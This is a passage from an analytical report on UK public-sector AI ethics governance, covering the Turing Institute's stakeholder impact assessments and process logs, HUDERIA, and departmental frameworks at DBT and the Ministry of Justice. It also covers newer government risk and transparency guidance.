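HUDERIA isn't legally binding, and countries that have joined the Council's AI treaty don't have to use it. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved the Methodology in February 2025 and the first part of the HUDERIA Model, a set of supporting materials, a year later. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024), which announced the Methodology's adoption, the Model was due in 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, recorded the launch of a HUDERIA Academy and Platform in June 2025. When the Council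 published the Methodology and Model together in April 2026, the Model covered only COBRA. The Council still had to develop the resources for stakeholder engagement and the guidance on roles and responsibilities.

### Who can stop a project?

The main objection to the SIA is that teams assess their own projects. A team chooses whom to consult, interprets the answers and judges whether the project is permissible, and no score or threshold requires it to stop. In the planning case, even a vote against the system makes no difference. Like the process log, the SIA provides plenty for an outside authority to ask about, but it doesn't set up such an authority.

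The criticism of HUDERIA's index suggests that a numerical threshold would be a poor solution. The result would depend on debatable weights, and a team that wanted to proceed could lower its estimate of likelihood. On the 2021 scale, a drop of one point would turn a very high risk of 8 into a high risk of 7. Leslie and colleagues didn't make even the top band an automatic stop. A score of 8 or more leads to consultation with experts and stakeholders on whether the team can make the risk tolerable.

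Other people can check the team's judgement if they can see it, which is why the loss of the 2019 duty to publish matters. A resident who read the planning team's second SIA before launch could have asked what would happen to the green spaces. The 2023 questions are better than the 2019 ones, but a team can answer them largely in private, so in this respect the older version protects the public more. A public body could complete the newer template and publish it while someone still has the power to delay the launch.

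## How the tools fit with existing government checks, and who has used them

In the 2019 guide, Leslie described only in broad terms how it fits with existing government processes. He meant it to supplement the Data Ethics Framework, followed the alpha and beta phases, and pointed out which of his principles data protection law already makes binding. Leslie and colleagues were more specific in their 2023 workbook on SIAs. A team that completes an SIA must still carry out any required DPIA or EIA. They argue that these two assessments go "only part of the way" towards identifying how an AI system could affect people and society, and intend the SIA to cover the rest.

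### The SIA beside the two legal assessments

| | SIA | DPIA | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A team follows the Turing guidance on an AI project | Processing of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | A public body's project could affect people with protected characteristics |
| Legal force | None | Data protection law requires it | The law requires public bodies to consider equality, but not to use a particular form |
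| Scope | Possible harms and benefits to individuals and society | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, its risks, and measures to reduce them | Effects on people with protected characteristics, and ways to promote equality |
| Timing | During design, after testing the model, and repeatedly once the system is live | Before the processing starts | Before the decision to start a project, during implementation and afterwards |
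| Publication | Before launch in the 2019 version; no such instruction in the 2023 one | Good practice | Good practice |

Leslie and colleagues call both of the other assessments "obligatory", which is slightly too strong for the EIA. The UK Government's Data and AI Ethics Framework says that public bodies must assess and document a project's effects on equality, but that there is no set way to record them. Leslie and colleagues also describe the EIA in terms of race, gender and disability, whereas the government lists nine protected characteristics, including age, religion and sexual orientation. A team that relied on the workbook to understand equality law could miss several of these characteristics.

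The workbook's housing case shows what the legal assessments can miss. The council's model mainly uses data about sites rather than people, so the council might not need a DPIA. An EIA should identify the needs of disabled residents looking for accessible homes. But a team could complete both assessments without considering the loss of a community garden or a row of local shops, unless it mainly affected a protected group.

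A team can still reuse much of its work:

- The Data Factsheet's account of where the data came from and how the team stores it can go into the DPIA.
- Privacy harms that the team identifies in the SIA belong in the DPIA's list of risks, along with the measures to reduce them.
- The SIA's answers about discrimination and vulnerable groups can go into the EIA, once the team has sorted them by protected characteristic.
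- One round of consultation can inform all three, if the team plans its questions with all three in mind.

A team can't easily carry over its conclusions from a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to a stakeholder impact assessment (SIA). In a DPIA, it judges whether a use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, while in an SIA it judges whether the project is ethically permissible. For example, a council could have a lawful reason to process residents' data for a service that most of them would find unacceptable.

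Some public bodies already combine the legal assessments, which can be risky. When the Alan Turing Institute launched its workbooks in November 2023, Robert Bancroft of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, said that public bodies mostly considered equality within their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). According to Queen Mary University of London's report of the event, he warned that any change to the rules on DPIAs would therefore affect how they considered fairness. Even under the existing rules, a team may not do a DPIA if its system doesn't process personal data in a high-risk way, and it could then fail to examine equality too.

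His colleague Claire Lesko said that some local authorities hadn't at first realised that AI was in use within their remit. An authority in that position wouldn't start an SIA, and it might not know to ask the right questions in the assessments it was already doing.

### The Department for Business and Trade

At least two departments have adapted the Turing Institute's tools to their own work. The Department for Business and Trade, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, has published more about what happened after it adapted them.

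Data science teams at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had already built statistical models, but generative AI meant that any member of staff could use an online service run from outside the department. In his foreword to the guide that The Alan Turing Institute prepared for DBT, Jason Kitcat, the department's director of digital, data and technology, wrote that large language models were much harder to understand than earlier techniques. He wanted the department's decisions to remain open to challenge.

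According to *Ensuring the safe and effective use of AI* (Livermore, 2024), DBT responded by volunteering for a review by the Government Internal Audit Agency, which recommended, among other things, a clear process for approving uses of AI. DBT then commissioned the Turing to tailor the PBG Framework to the department. DBT's own approval process took effect at the start of 2024 and covers models built in-house and tools from outside suppliers.

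Staff who want to develop or use AI fill in a form and must give assurances that they have considered ethical issues, such as whether the system could disadvantage certain groups, and that the work has a sound legal basis. DBT built the process on its Information Risk Assurance Process, which already covered data protection and cyber security. Specialists in those fields kept their existing role and worked with the AI team where their concerns overlapped, for instance on the risk that a model would generate false information about someone.

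By August 2024, staff had made 28 submissions, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *How our AI governance framework is enabling responsible use of AI* (2024). They wanted to forecast global trade, transcribe ministerial interviews, find trends in trade agreements and check whether job adverts would appeal to a broad range of candidates. None of the uses involved automated decisions about individuals. About two-thirds of the submissions concerned generative AI, but the split was more even among those approved or close to approval.

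DBT approves traditional machine learning more quickly because it considers the risks familiar and the results easier to interpret. Leslie's test, by contrast, depends mainly on what a system could do to people. A simple statistical model that ranks benefit claimants could cause far more harm than a chatbot that summarises internal documents. DBT's faster approval is reasonable as long as its models aren't used in decisions about individuals, but another department would need to check that the same is true of its own models before copying it.

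Every submission received feedback, and in many cases the applicants changed their approach. A few chose a different language model, but more often they paid closer attention to where their data would go, even when it wasn't personal. DBT had planned to review the process after about 50 uses, but it was already adjusting it after 28 because colleagues in cyber security and technical design had suggested improvements.

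DBT is less clear about whether it can refuse a proposed use. It describes the process as a way to enable safe AI, not as an "approvals body which prohibits the use of AI". But it also planned an internal register showing the approval status of each proposed use. An applicant presumably can't proceed without approval, but DBT doesn't report turning anyone down.

### The Ministry of Justice

The Ministry of Justice helped to test the activities in the SIA workbook before the Turing published it. In June 2025, the ministry released its own framework, which the Turing produced after working with ministry staff for a long time. *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework* (2025) sets out five SAFE-D Principles: Sustainability, Accountability, Fairness, Explainability and Data Responsibility.

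The Turing's six SSAFE-D Principles include Safety as a separate principle, but the ministry's do not. The ministry covers safe and reliable results under Sustainability, where Leslie put technical safety in 2019. It also puts clear roles and a single point of contact there, although Leslie would have put both under accountability.

The ministry still has teams return to the same ethical questions as a project progresses. Its lifecycle has design, development and deployment phases, divided into thirteen stages. Teams hold a workshop in each phase, first to identify how the principles apply, then to reflect on the work so far, and finally to gain assurance about the deployed system. They also answer a questionnaire during development and deployment.

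The Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025) also keeps most of the Turing's Stakeholder Engagement Process. Teams follow the same three steps and choose among the same four degrees of participation. A column in the booklet shows how much agency each degree gives people. "Inform" and "consult" are both rated low, so a team that runs an online survey can't claim to have shared much control.

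In the ministry's version, a main aim of engagement is to gain a "social license", meaning that stakeholders, especially those most at risk of harm, accept the project's goals and likely effects. This standard is hard to meet in criminal justice, where the people most at risk may include defendants and prisoners. It could also encourage a team to use engagement to win acceptance for a project it has already chosen, which is close to the cosmetic engagement that Leslie and colleagues warned about.

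The ministry's introduction doesn't name the SIA, the PBG Log or the SUM Values. The workshops and questionnaires seem to do much of what the SIA did, and the ministry still expects teams to document their actions as they go. But a reader who wants a single assessment that the team updates three times, or a single log that links the records, would have to assemble it from several booklets and worksheets.

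The framework shares two features with the Turing's own guidance. The project team is responsible for completing the framework and decides how often to revisit it, although the ministry's Data Ethics Team and a network of "champions" can help. The framework also doesn't replace DPIAs or the ministry's other required checks.

### Where the tools stand in current guidance

The 2019 guidance is still available, but the government no longer gives it much prominence. In August 2026, the UK Government's 2019 introduction to AI was on GOV.UK without a withdrawal notice and still listed Leslie's guide as related guidance. *Understanding artificial intelligence*, the introduction's landing page, states that public bodies "should follow this guidance". But a newer government collection, *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*, omits Leslie's guide, as does the Government Analysis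 Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, a list of guidance approved for use in government.

A civil servant is more likely to find the guide through the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, the general handbook that the UK Government (2025) published in February 2025. In its advice on transparency, the government recommends Leslie's guide as "the UK's national public sector AI ethics and safety guidance" and says the guide's process-based governance framework can help teams document proportionate action. The Playbook also uses Leslie's two parts of accountability, answerability and auditability, and adds a third, liability, which requires everyone involved, including suppliers, to act lawfully and understand their legal obligations.

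Later government guidance also includes the process log. In the Data and AI Ethics Framework of December 2025, the UK Government says that teams on any project that uses data must record their main decisions and keep a process log showing that they have handled the data responsibly. The framework is guidance, so this requirement lacks the legal force of the duty to carry out a DPIA, but it covers more than the sample log in the DBT guide, which had no column for decisions. The government also recommends that teams keep the framework's self-assessment tool with their other project documents.

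The government's newest addition deals with risk. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

Risk score = likelihood × impact

Scores therefore run from 1 to 25. A catastrophe with less than a 5 per cent chance of happening scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a negligible problem with more than an 80 per cent chance (5 × 1). Teams can add weights. They compare the result with their organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it has decided to accept.

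The toolkit follows the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk management, and defines a risk as an event that could affect "your objectives". It therefore starts with the public body's aims, while an SIA starts with the people affected, although harm to people and the environment is one of the toolkit's nine categories of risk. A team can use the two together by entering harms from the SIA in the risk workbook, which should show who owns each risk and what they are doing about it. A team can use an existing risk register instead if it contains the same information.

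The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the only one of these checks that requires publication. Central government departments, and arm's length bodies that provide public services or regularly deal with the public, must publish information about algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. The government recommends the standard to councils and other public bodies but doesn't require it. A team with a good process log would have most of the material for a record. But an ATRS record describes how and why a public body uses a tool, so readers wouldn't see the deliberation that an SIA contains.

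The government plans to keep changing this guidance. The Government Digital Service scheduled the first meeting of a Responsible AI Advisory Panel for March 2026 and an interactive version of the ethics framework for April. The panel was to choose priority topics for review and advice rather than review individual projects. Leslie was still directing the Turing's research on ethics and responsible innovation in December 2025, when the UK Government announced the new framework, but it is unclear who maintains the Institute's own series of workbooks in 2026.

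### Adoption and effect

The Turing's approach has influenced official guidance. Two departments have commissioned or published versions of it, and the government has included a process log in its main ethics framework. This doesn't show that the tools have changed a system or stopped a harmful one, because a department can adopt a framework, train its staff and complete every form without changing how its projects turn out.

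DBT's report that applicants often changed their approach is the best evidence of an effect, but the department was describing its own process, seven months after introducing it, and didn't say how many submissions changed. The most common change was to data flows, which DBT's data protection specialists might have raised without the Turing's help. DBT also doesn't say whether any applicant completed an SIA or kept a PBG Log. Its account suggests that it helps to have someone outside the project team read a proposal early and comment on it, but that is a feature of DBT's process more than of the 2019 tools.

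The Playbook gives a possible example of firmer evidence in its case study of GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot that the Government Digital Service built to answer questions using government web pages. The team completed a DPIA and removed personal data from the pages that the language model could access. It then tested the chatbot with experts and hundreds of users. Nearly 70 per cent of users found the answers useful, but accuracy was 80 per cent based on the experts' ratings, and the team concluded that it had to improve accuracy before putting the chatbot on the site.

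The team's account shows the steps from a check to a finding and then to a decision. It doesn't mention an SIA or a PBG Log, but the team may have left out other work, since the government asked contributors only for what they thought most relevant.

A department could show that the SIA works by publishing the first assessment, the concern the team identified in it, what the team did about that concern, and whether the second assessment showed that the change had helped. Including abandoned projects would be better still. Outsiders can currently learn far more about how departments intend to use the tools than about the results of using them.

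### Too much guidance, or enough room to adapt it?

A team in the Ministry of Justice that followed all this guidance would have five principles from its own department, seven from the Data and AI Ethics Framework, ten from the Playbook and nine categories of risk from the toolkit. Many of them overlap, but the same word can have different meanings, so a team can't simply copy its answers from one heading to another. The Turing uses "sustainability" mainly to mean a system's lasting effects on people and society. The Data and AI Ethics Framework separates "societal impact" from "environmental sustainability", and the ministry's version of sustainability includes safety and project roles.

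DBT designed its process to avoid this duplication, but still had to reword its form because the form was directing people to processes they had already begun, including DPIAs. A large department has specialists to notice and fix such problems. At the 2023 launch, Rebeka Wilson of the Local Government Association described councils with gaps in capability and very different levels of readiness for AI. Those councils would find it hardest to work out which of several voluntary documents they could ignore.

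The argument for adaptable guidance is that public bodies do very different work. A ministry that deals with prisoners needs different examples and consultation methods from a department that forecasts trade. Each also has its own checks, and staff are more likely to follow a new process if it fits the checks they already know. The Government Analysis Function presents departmental frameworks as additions to the central one and tells staff to consult their own department's guidance first. The government has also tried to align its documents, after gathering feedback from more than 100 users for the 2025 revision of the ethics framework.

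Departments have good reasons to adapt the tools by choosing their own examples, questions and methods of engagement, but weaker reasons to decide for themselves whether to publish an assessment or who can reject a project. Much of the confusion would be fairly easy to fix. DBT's plan to make one form the "first port of call" is sensible, and a department could go further by marking which answers also count towards the DPIA, the EIA and the ATRS record. A small council would need someone else to do that work, and central government is the obvious candidate because it wrote most of the documents.
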